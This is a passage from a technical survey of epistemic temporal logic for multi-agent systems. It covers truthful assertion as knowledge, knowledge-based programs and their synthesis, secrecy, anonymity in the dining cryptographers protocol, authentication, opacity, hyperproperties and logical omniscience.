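Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, in *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), develop a more systematic approach. They replace the system with a simpler one in which agents have perfect information and a formula can be true, false or undefined. If the result is true or false, it also holds for the original system. If it is undefined, the program can refine the simpler system and try again. No such procedure can always reach a definite answer, because the original problem is undecidable. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic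 Ability* (2023) extends the idea to logics with more than three truth values.

Arias and colleagues recommend memoryless strategies with partial information for practical use. They extend ATL with real-time limits and run a small example with such strategies in the model checker IMITATOR. Memoryless strategies can still use a finite memory if the modeller builds it into the agent's local state, as with the valve agent's stored bit. This works well for a device whose storage the modeller knows. If agent a is an opponent whose storage is unknown, the verdict "agent a cannot keep p from the auditor" covers only strategies that fit in the memory the modeller gave it, and an opponent with a longer memory might still succeed.

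## Asserting only what one knows

An operator who acts on the valve agent's reports wants it to say that the valve is open only when it knows this. For any fact p, the requirement is

always (the agent says p → the agent knows p)

where the arrow means "if ... then". A model checker treats this like any other formula with K, but it needs a basic fact for "the agent says p". Basic facts describe global states, whereas speaking is an action that takes the system from one global state to the next. The ISPL program for the valve, for example, has an action report_open, but defines all its basic facts from variables. The modeller therefore has to record assertions in the state.

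van der Meyden and Vardi (2013), in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, add each agent's latest assertions to the environment's state, with a basic fact "said" for each statement of interest. The record appears one step after the agent speaks, so the formula must compare what the agent knows now with what the record contains at the next moment. Otherwise an agent that correctly reports a closed valve would seem to break the rule if the valve opened during that step. The record should also stay out of the agent's local state, because an agent that could read its last report would remember its last reading, and might know more than the real device does.

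In the ISPL program, the Monitor reports "open" exactly when its reading is "open", so the modeller can define "says open" from the reading. The two formulas at the end of the program then express the requirement. It holds for reports of "closed" but fails for reports of "open"; the counterexample is a closed valve with a stuck sensor. The requirement fails for "open" even when the valve is open and the sensor works, although the report is then true. To satisfy it, the Monitor could stay silent when it reads "open", or report only "the valve is open or the sensor is stuck".

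### Why the requirement amounts to accuracy

The state that shows the Monitor's lack of knowledge is also one in which its report is false. There is always such a state if the agent's local state determines what it says, meaning that in any two reachable situations with the same local state, the agent says p in both or in neither. Under this assumption, the following two statements are true of exactly the same systems:

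- Whenever the agent says p, it knows p.
- Whenever the agent says p, p is true.

The second follows from the first because K p implies p. For the other direction, suppose that p is true whenever the agent says it, and that the agent says p in situation g. Let h be any reachable situation where the agent has the same local state as in g. The local state determines what the agent says, so it says p in h too, and p is therefore true in h. Thus p holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from g, which is the definition of K p.

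The equivalence holds for whole systems, not for single reports. An agent can make a true report without knowing that it is true, but then the agent makes the same report somewhere else in the run space where the report is false.

A model checker can therefore test the requirement without a knowledge operator, by looking for a reachable state with a false assertion. If the assertion depends only on the current observation, the result is the same for all four kinds of memory, because the kind of memory doesn't affect whether the assertion is true. Giving the agent the right amount of memory in the model still matters for determining whether it knew p on a particular occasion.

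This equivalence is a case of what Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. If an action may occur only when some condition is true, then the agent must know that the condition is true whenever it acts. His proof is essentially the one above, with any action in place of "says p". The action must be "conscious", meaning that the agent's local state determines whether it occurs.

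One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money. Alice has enough, but the machine refuses to pay her because it has lost its connection to the bank. The bank's rule depends only on whether she has enough money, but a machine that obeys it in every run must also refuse when it doesn't know whether she does.

In another example, printing a number is close to asserting something. Four computers in a row each hold a number, and the first must print the largest of the four and nothing else. It holds 75 and receives the message that the second holds 100. If the third might hold 150, the first computer does not know that 100 is the largest and must not print it. But if each computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received from further down the row, the first computer can conclude from the same message that 100 is the largest. So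 what a computer can learn from a message depends on the rules that all the computers follow. A computer can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose that messages take one step and computers forward only numbers larger than any they have already sent. Then a first computer that has a clock and knows the length of the row can print 100 at moment 3 if nothing larger has arrived.

Moses also proves a version for several agents. If they must act at the same moment or not at all, each condition for acting must be common knowledge among them. Suppose the valve agent and the technician who sees only the sensor's condition may make only joint statements, all of which must be true. They can never jointly state that the valve is open, because this is never common knowledge between them.

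### Random assertions

The proof fails if the agent chooses at random whether to speak. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and says "I am speaking now" if it lands heads. The statement is true whenever the agent makes it. But before the toss, the agent's local state is the same whether or not it is about to speak, so it does not know that it will. The step from g to h fails because the agent may speak in g and stay silent in h. The other direction still holds, so an agent that says p only when it knows p is accurate even if it speaks at random.

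*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) works out when randomness matters. It considers finite systems with known probabilities in which every agent has a clock, and defines an agent's degree of belief in p as the probability of p given the agent's local state. Random choices don't break the equivalence if p depends only on what has happened so far, as the valve's position does. The agent could then also have spoken in h without changing whether p is true there, so p must be true in h. The equivalence can fail only if p depends on the agent's choice or on later events, such as how the listener reacts to the message.

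The main result covers assertions that are true most of the time. If asserting p is a deterministic action or p depends only on the past, the probability that p is true when the agent asserts it is the same as the agent's average degree of belief in p at those moments. Suppose the valve is open half the time and the sensor is stuck with probability 1%. An agent that reports "open" the first time its sensor reads "open" is right in 99% of cases, and its degree of belief is 99% each time, although it never knows that the valve is open.

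The average can hide individual reports that the agent has every reason to think false. In an example that Zamir and Moses take from Halpern and Tuttle, Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% probability of getting lost. If he receives at least one, he replies "Yes" and fires a gun at the next moment. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. His reply also has a 10% probability of getting lost. Alice fires at the same moment as Bob would, whatever she hears.

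| What Alice receives | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 100% |
| Nothing | 10% | 99% |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0% |

Bob fires in 99% of the cases in which Alice does, and when she fires, her average degree of belief that he is firing is also 99%. But if Alice's action were to say "Bob is firing", she would meet a requirement of 95% accuracy even though, in 0.9% of cases, she would say it while certain that it was false. A requirement of 100% accuracy would rule this out.

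High accuracy limits how often an agent makes an assertion while its degree of belief is low. Zamir and Moses show that if an agent's assertions are true with probability 99%, its degree of belief is at least 90% in at least 90% of the cases in which it makes them. But its degree of belief may rarely reach the required accuracy. For example, they construct systems in which an agent's assertions are true 95% of the time, while its degree of belief is 100% in one case in a hundred and about 94.9% in the rest.

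### What the requirement leaves out

Since the requirement is equivalent to accuracy, meeting it shows that an agent's reports are reliable but not that the agent is sincere. Suppose a program stores an estimate of the valve's position and always reports the opposite. If a wiring fault also inverts the estimate, every report is true. The program passes because its stored estimate determines the valve's position, even though it never reports that estimate. The original Monitor fails, although it reports what its sensor shows. To describe sincerity, we need an operator for belief, which can be false.

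A monitor that never reports anything also passes, so the requirement doesn't forbid withholding information. To forbid it, we need the converse, "always, if the agent knows p, it says p", for each p that the operator should hear about. This formula does not reduce to accuracy. van der Meyden and Vardi point out that knowledge operators let us require an agent to act as soon as it has enough information, and cite work on a robot that must halt as soon as it knows it is inside a goal region. The choice of memory does affect the verdict here. With perfect recall, an agent that has read "closed" earlier may now know that the valve is open, and the converse would require it to report this even if the device has lost the earlier reading.

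True statements can mislead. Suppose the Monitor knows that the sensor reads "open" and reports this. An operator who has never heard of stuck sensors will conclude that the valve is open. Adding K for the operator does not capture this mistake, because K covers all the runs in the model, including those with a stuck sensor, so the operator in the model never draws the false conclusion.

When a statement is vague, the modeller has to decide which p to check. Suppose the Monitor reports "nothing unusual at the valve". The Monitor may fail if this means that the valve is open, but it passes if this means only that the reading is "open". Model checking cannot determine which meaning the operator will take from the report.

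### "If you know p, say p"

Instead of checking a finished program, a designer can write the requirement into the program. Fagin and colleagues gave a precise meaning to knowledge-based programs, whose instructions test what the agent knows. For the valve agent, the program could be:

```
repeat forever:
  if K(valve open)    report "open"
  if K(valve closed)  report "closed"
  otherwise           stay silent
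```

The same text works in different plants. If sensors never stick, the agent reports every reading. If they may stick, an agent without memory or a clock reports only "closed". If the agent has perfect recall, a sensor never changes condition, and the valve stays open until moment 10, the agent can also report "open" up to moment 9. After that, it can report "open" whenever it reads "open" and has read "closed" before.

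The meaning of a knowledge-based program seems circular, because what the agent knows depends on the run space, which depends on what the agent does, which depends on what it knows. Fagin and colleagues avoid this by starting from an ordinary program, whose actions depend directly on the agent's local state. Its runs form a run space in which every test for knowledge is either true or false. The ordinary program implements the knowledge-based program if it always does what the knowledge-based program prescribes given those truth values.

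van der Meyden and Vardi note that a knowledge-based program may have no implementation, one or several. Even "if you know p, say p, and otherwise stay silent" can behave in all three ways. Take a device that observes nothing and does not remember whether it has spoken.

| p | Implementations without a clock | Implementations with a clock |
|---|---|---|
| "I have not spoken before" | none | one: speak at moment 0 only |
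| "I will speak again" | two: always speak, or never speak | two: always speak, or never speak |

Without a clock, the device has the same local state at every moment, so it must either always speak or never speak. Let p be "I have not spoken before". If the device never speaks, p is always true, so it knows p and should speak. If it always speaks, p is false from moment 1 on. The device cannot distinguish moment 0 from moment 1, so it never knows p and should stay silent. Neither behavior is therefore consistent with what the device should do. With a clock, the device knows p at moment 0 and speaks, and after that it knows that p is false.

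Now let p be "I will speak again". If the device always speaks, it knows p and should go on speaking. If it never speaks, p is false and it should stay silent. Each program is therefore consistent with its own run space.

A program has exactly one implementation if every agent has a clock and the tests concern only the present and the past. The agents' knowledge at moment 0 then depends only on the initial states. That knowledge determines their actions at moment 0, which determine the states possible at moment 1, and so on. The consensus program for which Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to find decision rules meets this condition, because it tests only for common knowledge about the computers' initial preferences.

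### Deriving a program from a specification

A specification is more general than a knowledge-based program. It can be any formula about knowledge and time, such as "the agent always knows whether the switch is on", and the task is to find a program that makes the formula true in every run. For one agent with synchronous perfect recall, van der Meyden and Vardi give an algorithm that finds such a program or shows that none exists.

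The algorithm works with a tree in which each node is one possible list of observations. Each node's label gives the agent's next actions, the situations the agent considers possible, and the parts of the formula that are true in each situation. The labels must agree with one another. For example, every situation in a label must follow from one in the label before it, and a claim that something will happen later must come true in some run from there. The algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trees with correct labels, then checks whether it accepts any tree. If it does, the check also produces a tree that a finite-state program can generate.

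This synthesis takes time exponential in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Synthesis without knowledge operators already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so allowing them does not raise the worst-case complexity. With two agents who observe different things, the problem is undecidable in general, for the same kind of reason as with strategies, but it is decidable if all communication is by broadcast.

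A program may satisfy its specification in a way the designer did not intend. In van der Meyden and Vardi's example, a switch has a faulty light, which may be off when the switch is on but is never on when the switch is off. The switch may turn itself off at any time. The agent sees only the light, and at each moment it can either flip the switch or do nothing. If the switch is on at the start, the program "flip the switch at every step" satisfies the specification that the agent always knows whether the switch is on. The switch then alternates between on and off, so the agent can work out its position from the number of observations so far. If the initial position is unknown, no program works, because the light may be off at moment 0.

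The specification "say p only if you know p" is even easier to satisfy, because a program that never says anything satisfies it. The designer must also require the program to say p if it knows p to guarantee any reports.

The switch example also shows that a device can meet a specification about knowledge without storing that knowledge. A program that always flips the switch needs only one internal state, so that state carries no information about the switch's position. The device counts as knowing the position only because perfect recall defines knowledge by the full list of observations. Van der Meyden and Vardi rule this out by requiring the agent to announce what it knows. A device with a single state would make the same announcement every time, so it now needs at least two. They prove that a specification has a solution that meets this extra requirement exactly when it has a solution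 whose own states contain the knowledge in question. This matters in their example of a nuclear reactor, whose controller must keep the temperature low and also know when radiation is critical, so that it can tell the operator.

### Programs with ordinary variables

Model checkers such as MCMAS need a finite set of states, but ordinary programs compute with integers, so they can have infinitely many states. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to check such programs. The method translates questions about knowledge into formulas without K and passes them to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. The programs can test what an agent knows, and each variable has a list of the agents that can observe it.

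The translation of K uses the same idea as SMCDEL and requires p to be true for all possible values of the variables that the agent cannot observe. The valve example has the same variables as before: v (valve open), w (sensor works) and r (reading "open"). K (valve open) becomes "for all v and w, if r is true exactly when v is true or w is false, then v is true". When r is true, the solver can refute this by making both v and w false, which means the valve is closed and the sensor is stuck.

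The method works backwards from the program's last instruction to compute what must be true at the start for the formula to hold at the end. The agents have perfect recall, so each assignment stores the variable's old value in a new variable. A test of knowledge works like a public announcement, because everyone who sees the program continue learns that the test succeeded.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested this on the dining cryptographers. For 200 cryptographers, the solver took 0.3 seconds to confirm that one of them knows in advance that the protocol will reveal whether any of them paid. An earlier method by Gorogiannis and colleagues could not express this question, because it covered only what agents know after a program has run. Checking anonymity took much longer. The solver needed 31 seconds for 50 cryptographers and gave no answer within ten minutes for 100.

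Their other test, the puzzle of Cheryl's birthday, consists entirely of truthful statements about knowledge. Cheryl gives ten possible dates: 15, 16 and 19 May, 17 and 18 June, 14 and 16 July, and 14, 15 and 17 August. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day.

- Albert says that he doesn't know the date but knows that Bernard doesn't either. The days 18 and 19 each occur only once, so the month cannot be May or June.
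- Bernard says that he now knows. The day therefore cannot be 14, which leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August.
- Albert says that he now knows too, so the date is 16 July.

Each statement is informative only because the listener assumes that the speaker says what he knows, and the program includes this assumption.

*Program Semantics and Verification Technique for AI-Centred Programs* (Rajaona, Boureanu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for verifying programs that reason about what will be true after they and other programs have run. A program that reports "the tank will be empty after the next procedure" should know this before the procedure starts, and the method can check whether it does. The programming language has no loops, so if a monitor reports forever, an analyst can check only a fixed number of rounds at a time.

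## Secrecy and anonymity as limits on knowledge

A designer who wants honest reports requires an agent to know something before saying it. A security requirement is usually the reverse, that some observer o never comes to know a fact p:

always not K_o p

Lomuscio and colleagues translate secrecy into a temporal-epistemic formula that is easy to check. It keeps an agent from knowing p, but not from knowing that p is false. For example, a competitor who can read the valve's sensor but remembers nothing never knows that the valve is open, yet sometimes knows that it is closed.

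### Total secrecy and weaker versions

Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, start from a much stronger requirement. Agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to agent i if, for every local state of i and every local state of j, some reachable situation contains both. They prove that this is equivalent to i never knowing a fact that depends only on j's local state, unless that fact is true throughout the system. If we treat the valve as an agent whose local state is its position, total secrecy fails because the reading "closed" never occurs when the valve is open.

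Halpern and O'Neill consider total secrecy too strong for almost any real system, partly because it hides everything about j, including things i is allowed to see. Applying the requirement only to a chosen part of j's state, such as its outputs, avoids this problem.

The other reason is time. Suppose Bob's screen is blank at moment 0, and at moment 1 he types a secret bit, which stays on the screen. Alice sees only a clock. At moment 0 she knows that the screen is blank, and at moment 1 that it isn't, so Bob doesn't have total secrecy, although she never learns anything about the bit. Two weaker versions allow for this:

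| Version | What Alice must always consider possible |
|---|---|
| Total secrecy | Bob is now in any one of his local states |
| Synchronous secrecy | Bob is now in any local state that he could be in at this moment |
| Run-based secrecy | Bob is in any one of his local states at some moment of this run, past, present or future |

Bob has both synchronous and run-based secrecy in the example, but the two can differ when agents forget. Suppose Bob types the bit at moment 5 instead. At moment 1 Alice finds a note with the bit he is going to type, and at moment 2 she loses the note and forgets the bit. Bob still has synchronous secrecy, because at moment 1 his screen is blank in every run, and at moment 5 Alice no longer knows the bit. But he loses run-based secrecy, because at moment 1 she can rule out runs in which he types the other bit. Halpern and O'Neill prove that the two versions are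 equivalent when all agents have a clock and perfect recall.

Total secrecy is symmetric. If Alice can't rule out any of Bob's states, he can't rule out any of hers. Most applications need protection in only one direction, which secrecy for only part of an agent's state provides.

### Leaks that K does not register

An observer can become almost certain of a secret without knowing it. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, Bob types a random word, which the system shows on Alice's terminal. With a small probability, a cosmic ray strikes and the system shows her a random word instead. Whatever she sees, Bob could have typed any word, so he has synchronous secrecy.

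With 1,000 equally likely words, Alice initially assigns each a probability of 0.1%. If there is a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, then once she sees "apple", the probability that Bob typed it is 99.001%. Probabilistic secrecy rules this out by requiring that Alice's probability for any fact about Bob's state at a given moment be the same whatever she has observed.

An analyst often doesn't know how likely Bob is to type each word, but can still compare how probable Alice's observation is under each choice. Alice sees "apple" with probability 99.001% if Bob typed "apple" and 0.001% if he typed "pear", so seeing "apple" is strong evidence that he typed it, whatever his habits are. Halpern and O'Neill say that an observer gets no evidence about a choice if every observation is equally probable under all the options compatible with it.

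### The dining cryptographers

Anonymity is narrower than secrecy, because it hides only who did something. David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol is the standard example. Ann, Ben and Cleo have finished dinner at a round table, and the host tells them that someone has paid. Either one of them paid or an outside agency did. They want to find out whether one of them paid without revealing who.

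Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they see show the same side or different sides, except that anyone who paid announces the opposite. Suppose Ben paid, the Ann–Ben and Cleo–Ann coins show heads, and the Ben–Cleo coin shows tails.

| | Coins seen | Truth | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | heads, heads | same | "same" |
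| Ben (paid) | heads, tails | different | "same" |
| Cleo | tails, heads | different | "different" |

If nobody paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, because the coins must switch between heads and tails an even number of times around the table. One reversed announcement makes the number odd. Here there is one "different", so everyone learns that one of the three paid.

Cleo did not pay, and she cannot see the Ann–Ben coin. Both possibilities for it fit what she has seen and heard:

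| Ann–Ben coin | What Ann saw | What Ben saw | Whose "same" was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | same | different | Ben's |
| tails | different | same | Ann's |

So Cleo can't tell whether Ann or Ben paid. Similarly, Ann can't tell whether Ben or Cleo paid, because she can't see the Ben–Cleo coin. Cleo paid if it shows heads, and Ben paid if it shows tails.

The run space has 32 combinations, from eight coin results and four possible payers (Ann, Ben, Cleo or the agency). Before the announcements, Cleo considers six of them possible, with two results for the hidden coin and three possible payers. Two remain possible after an odd number of "different" announcements, and only one remains after an even number. In the even case, she also knows how the hidden coin landed, since she can trust Ann's announcement.

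For Cleo, the specification is:

```
always (everyone has spoken and Cleo did not pay
   -> K_Cleo (the agency paid)
      or ( K_Cleo (Ann paid or Ben paid)
           and not K_Cleo (Ann paid)
           and not K_Cleo (Ben paid) ) )
```

The condition that Cleo did not pay is needed because a payer knows who paid. By symmetry, checking one cryptographer is enough. *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020) gives a second requirement, that if the agency paid, this is common knowledge among the cryptographers after the announcements. Researchers usually check this as well.

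van der Meyden and Su (2004), in *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers*, verified the protocol with binary decision diagrams. Their algorithm handles one agent with synchronous perfect recall. They argue that earlier methods for checking security protocols could not verify this one because of its information-theoretic nature. A tool that searches for a run in which an intruder gets hold of a secret message, for example, would find nothing to look for, because the announcements are public and the question is whether two runs look the same to Cleo.

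The protocol then became a benchmark for model checkers such as MCMAS. Practical systems run many rounds of it in a row. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010) prove that a simpler model can replace such a multi-round protocol without changing the truth of a large class of formulas about knowledge, including formulas about what agents know about each other's knowledge.

The specification covers only observers who work alone. Suppose a fourth cryptographer, Dan, sits between Cleo and Ann. Neither Ann nor Cleo can tell on her own whether Ben paid. But they sit on either side of Ben, so together they see both his coins and can check whether his announcement was true if they share what they saw. They therefore have distributed knowledge of whether he paid. To test the protocol against collusion, the analyst has to replace K with the operator for distributed knowledge.

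### Degrees of anonymity

Halpern and O'Neill define several versions of anonymity in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*. In the table, Ben has done something that at most one person does, and the last column describes an observer other than Ben.

| Version | What must be true of the observer |
|---|---|
| Minimal anonymity | Does not know that Ben did it |
| Anonymity up to a set of suspects | Considers it possible of each suspect that he or she did it |
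| Total anonymity | The same, where the suspects are all the agents except the observer |
| k-anonymity | The same for some set of k suspects, which may differ from case to case |
| α-anonymity | Gives a probability below α that Ben did it |
| Strong probabilistic anonymity | Gives Ben the same probability as every other suspect |
| Conditional anonymity | After learning that somebody else did it, gives Ben the probability he had beforehand, given that fact |

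Minimal anonymity is weak because it can hold even when the observer has narrowed the possibilities down to two people. Total anonymity implies minimal anonymity only if there are at least three agents. Halpern and O'Neill illustrate the two-agent case with a student who has a single roommate and so can't leave dirty dishes anonymously.

The dining cryptographers protocol gives anonymity up to the other two cryptographers when the observer is one of the three, and up to all three when the observer is an outsider who hears only the announcements. Herbivore, a system for sending anonymous messages, divides its users into groups that each run the protocol, so a sender is anonymous up to their group.

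The versions without probability can all hold even when the observer is nearly sure who paid. Suppose everyone knows that the Ann–Ben coin lands heads 90% of the time, and that Ann and Ben were equally likely to pay. In the example, heads means that Ben paid, so Cleo is 90% sure that he did, but the specification above is still true. In *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, Huang, Luo and van der Meyden extended MCK to check an agent's probabilities under perfect recall, and tested the extension on this protocol.

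A low probability may not protect Ben either. Halpern and O'Neill consider an observer who gives one person a 10% probability of having done something and each of 1,000 others 0.09%. This satisfies α-anonymity for α = 11%, but the observer still considers that person about 111 times as likely as anyone else to have done it.

Strong probabilistic anonymity would prevent this, but it is often unattainable. If someone gives a university five million dollars anonymously, people will already suspect some donors more than others, and the gift cannot make these suspicions equal. Conditional anonymity requires only that the observer learn nothing about who did it beyond the fact that somebody did. Suppose Ann is known to be generous, so that if one of the three paid, the probability is 80% that it was Ann and 10% each for Ben and Cleo. An outsider should still assign these probabilities after the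 announcements. If Ben paid, Ann should assign 50% each to him and Cleo, while Cleo should assign 8/9 to Ann. Chaum's original proof shows that the protocol has this property for any such starting probabilities, provided the coins are fair.

Conditional anonymity also has a weakness, because it holds trivially for Ann if everyone already knows that only she would ever pay, since nobody learns anything new.

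Anonymity and secrecy don't imply each other. Ben's total secrecy protects facts that depend only on his own state, but an observer may still find out that Ann and Cleo did not pay, in which case Ben loses his anonymity. Ben can also be anonymous as a payer while the observer knows everything else about him.

### Authentication as nested knowledge

Some security requirements specify what agents must know instead of what they must not know. For example, two parties who set up a secret key want to be sure that they share it with each other. Lomuscio and colleagues express mutual authentication as one participant knowing that the other knows that they share a key.

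Suppose Alice makes a new key and sends it to Bob. An intruder can block messages but cannot read or forge them. Let p be "Alice and Bob both have the key".

| Message that arrives | What its recipient now knows |
|---|---|
| Alice sends the key | Bob knows p |
| Bob confirms | Alice knows that Bob knows p |
| Alice confirms that she received his confirmation | Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows p |

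After three messages, each knows that the other knows p. More messages would add more levels of nested knowledge but would never produce common knowledge, for the same reason as with the two generals.

A stronger intruder can sometimes exploit the fact that people take part in several exchanges at once. Suppose Alice and Bob already share a key, and Alice wants to check that Bob is there. She sends him a new random number and accepts if she gets it back encoded with the key. The requirement is

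always (Alice accepts → K_Alice (Bob has encoded her number))

If the model contains only this exchange, the formula is true, because only Bob could have encoded the number. But if Alice also answers such requests, the intruder can intercept her number and send it back to her as if Bob were checking whether she is there. Alice encodes it, and the intruder returns her reply to her as Bob's answer. She accepts it, although Bob has done nothing. The protocol can prevent this by requiring every answer to include the name of the person who encoded it.

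A result of "true" for such a protocol therefore covers only as many simultaneous exchanges as the model contains. The analyst also has to include the intruder's possible moves in the run space, since Alice's knowledge depends on what the intruder could have done. Compilers such as the one used with MCMAS for key-establishment protocols generate these models, so the analyst doesn't have to write them by hand. K doesn't account for how computing power affects what intruders can infer from coded messages, so Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing it with algorithmic knowledge in such cases.

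### Opacity and fault diagnosis

An engineer wants an observer to find out about a fault, and a security analyst wants an observer not to find out about a secret event. Bollig and colleagues express the second requirement with the same operator that they use for diagnosis. For a secret event s, the requirement is opacity:

always not K_o (once s)

They show that this is equivalent to the usual definition of opacity, in which every history containing the secret event looks the same to the observer as some history of the same length without it.

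The three systems with a steady signal that illustrated diagnosis earlier also illustrate opacity, here for an observer with perfect recall and a clock.

| What happens to the signal | Does the observer learn of every event? | Is the event opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | no | yes |
| It is missing for the step in which the event happens | yes, at once | no |
| It changes permanently, at an arbitrary time after the event | yes, but with no time limit | no |

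Diagnosis requires that the observer learn of the event in every run in which it happens, while opacity requires that the observer learn of it in none. If the event interrupts the signal in some runs but not in others, the system meets neither requirement, so a failure of diagnosis does not guarantee opacity.

Like the formula for the valve, opacity protects only one answer. The observer may be certain that the event has not happened. Bollig and colleagues therefore define a two-sided version,

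always not (K_o (once s) or K_o (not once s))

which suits a confidential yes-or-no value fixed at the start of a run. The system whose signal never changes satisfies it, because at every moment the observer considers both answers possible.

Several observers can also share the task of diagnosis. In the decentralized version, after every fault at least one of them must know that it has happened. This requires more than distributed knowledge. The valve agent and the technician can have distributed knowledge that a valve is open even though neither could raise an alarm alone.

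### Knowledge as a property of sets of runs

A log of a single run can't show whether Cleo knows who paid, because what she knows depends on which other runs are possible, though it can show that a program divided by zero or that the cryptographers counted an odd number of "different" announcements.

This affects how programmers can safely refine a design. Suppose a programmer implements the dining cryptographers protocol with a faulty random number generator, so that the Ann–Ben coin always shows heads. Every run of the program is also a run of the original protocol, so any requirement on single runs that the protocol meets still holds, such as "the number of 'different' announcements is odd exactly when one of the three paid". But the run in which the hidden coin showed tails is no longer possible, and Cleo now knows that Ben paid. Secrecy proved for a design may therefore fail for a program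 that does only what the design allows, because removing runs can give an observer knowledge.

A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of runs. HyperLTL and HyperCTL* extend temporal logic to express hyperproperties by naming runs, as in "for every run x there is a run y such that ...". K can be defined in a similar way. On run x at moment m, an agent with synchronous perfect recall knows p if p holds at moment m in every run y that has given the agent the same observations as x up to then.

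Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat prove in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* that HyperCTL* and the temporal-epistemic logic KCTL* can each express properties that the other can't. KCTL* contains both LTLK and CTLK and uses synchronous perfect recall.

KCTL* can express that an agent who sees only the time eventually knows that p is false, but HyperCTL* cannot. The property means that there is a moment at which p is false in every run. Expressing this in HyperCTL* would require picking the moment first and then looking at every run at that moment. But a HyperCTL* formula names only a fixed number of runs, and after the start it can introduce only runs that have been identical to the current one so far.

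Conversely, HyperLTL can express that there are two runs in which p holds up to a certain moment in one, fails at that moment in the other, and has the same value in both from then on. KCTL* cannot express this because it has no way to compare two particular runs at an unlimited number of moments. K moves from one run to another that has looked the same so far, and the formula can then no longer refer to the first run.

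Bozzelli and colleagues extend HyperCTL* to a logic that covers both HyperCTL* and KCTL* by adding operators for the past and the ability to introduce, at any moment, any run from the start of the system. Any KCTL* formula then has a translation that needs only two names for runs, and the logic can also express distributed knowledge. They leave open whether both additions are necessary to cover KCTL*. An earlier extension of HyperLTL, in which formulas may refer to basic facts that the model doesn't contain, can express LTLK. Model checking for the combined logic is decidable but non-elementary, as it is for KCTL*.

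Designers can use the same methods to require that people learn something. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, add "if it had been the case that ..." to LTLK. With this they can require that rejected job applicants always know of some change to their application that could have got them an offer. In their example, the recruiter's preferences vary from round to round, and an application succeeds if it matches them. The requirement holds if applicants see the preferences after each decision. It fails if they never see them, because a rejected applicant then knows that something should have been different, but not what. The same applications succeed in both versions of the system. They prove that model checking remains decidable by translating their logic into one that compares runs.

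## Logical omniscience and algorithmic knowledge

The secrecy requirement "always not K_o p" can fail for a system whose encryption nobody can break, because K_o p holds whenever p follows from what observer o has seen, even if nobody could work p out.

### How omniscience follows from the definition

A logical truth, such as "the valve is open or it is not", is true in every reachable situation, so by the definition of K every agent knows it. If q follows from facts an agent knows, the agent also knows q, however long the proof, because those facts, and therefore q, are true in every situation the agent considers possible.

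Logical omniscience extends to arithmetic, because a number has the same factors in every state. Suppose Bob picks two primes and publishes their product, 3,233. His primes are 53 and 61 in every reachable state where the published number is 3,233, so under K anyone who sees the number knows them. A person could find them with pencil and paper by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 53, the sixteenth prime. Nobody has a practical way to factor a well-chosen product of 600 digits on an ordinary computer, but under K anyone who sees that product also knows its factors.

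RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. Suppose Bob's public key consists of the numbers 3,233 and 17. To send him a number below 3,233, Alice raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and sends the remainder. For the message 65, the remainder is 2,790. No other message gives this remainder, so an eavesdropper who has seen the key and the number 2,790 knows, in the sense of K, that the message is 65, even if she cannot decrypt it. Real systems mix random digits into the message first, but the ciphertext and the key still fix the message. If Alice and Bob instead share a secret key, and another key would turn a different message into the same ciphertext, the eavesdropper may not know the message even in the sense of K.

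The requirements on assertions also make no sense for mathematics. "If the agent knows p, it says p" would require a program to state the factors of every number it receives. Any program that prints "3,233 = 53 × 61" satisfies "The agent says p only if it knows p", even if it picked the factors at random, because the equation is true in every state.

*Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's objection that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent that already knows all the consequences of what it knows.

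### Keeping K or adding a second notion

One response is to accept K as protocol designers use it, as a measure of the information a state carries. Klassen notes that in 1962 Hintikka mentioned, but did not favour, a similar reading in which K p means that p follows from what the agent knows.

On this reading, the result about 3,233 is correct, since the number determines its factors. K also sets an upper limit on what any program could establish, because it covers everything an observer with unlimited computing power could infer. The dining cryptographers protocol, for example, hides the payer even from such an observer. But when K p holds, the agent may not be able to use p.

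The other response keeps K and adds a second notion for what the agent can work out. Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed such a notion in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994).

### An algorithm in the local state

Their definition splits an agent's local state into an algorithm and the rest, called local data. The algorithm takes a formula and the local data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows p, written X p, when the algorithm returns "Yes" for p. "No" means that the agent does not know p, not that p is false, and "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows p.

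Suppose an agent receives a number, and its algorithm handles the question "is it not prime?" by dividing the number by the first ten primes, 2 to 29. For 3,237 the algorithm finds the divisor 3 and returns "Yes". For 3,233 it finds no divisor and returns "?". In the sense of K, the agent knows that neither number is prime, but it algorithmically knows this only for 3,237. If the algorithm used the first sixteen primes, the agent would algorithmically know this for both numbers.

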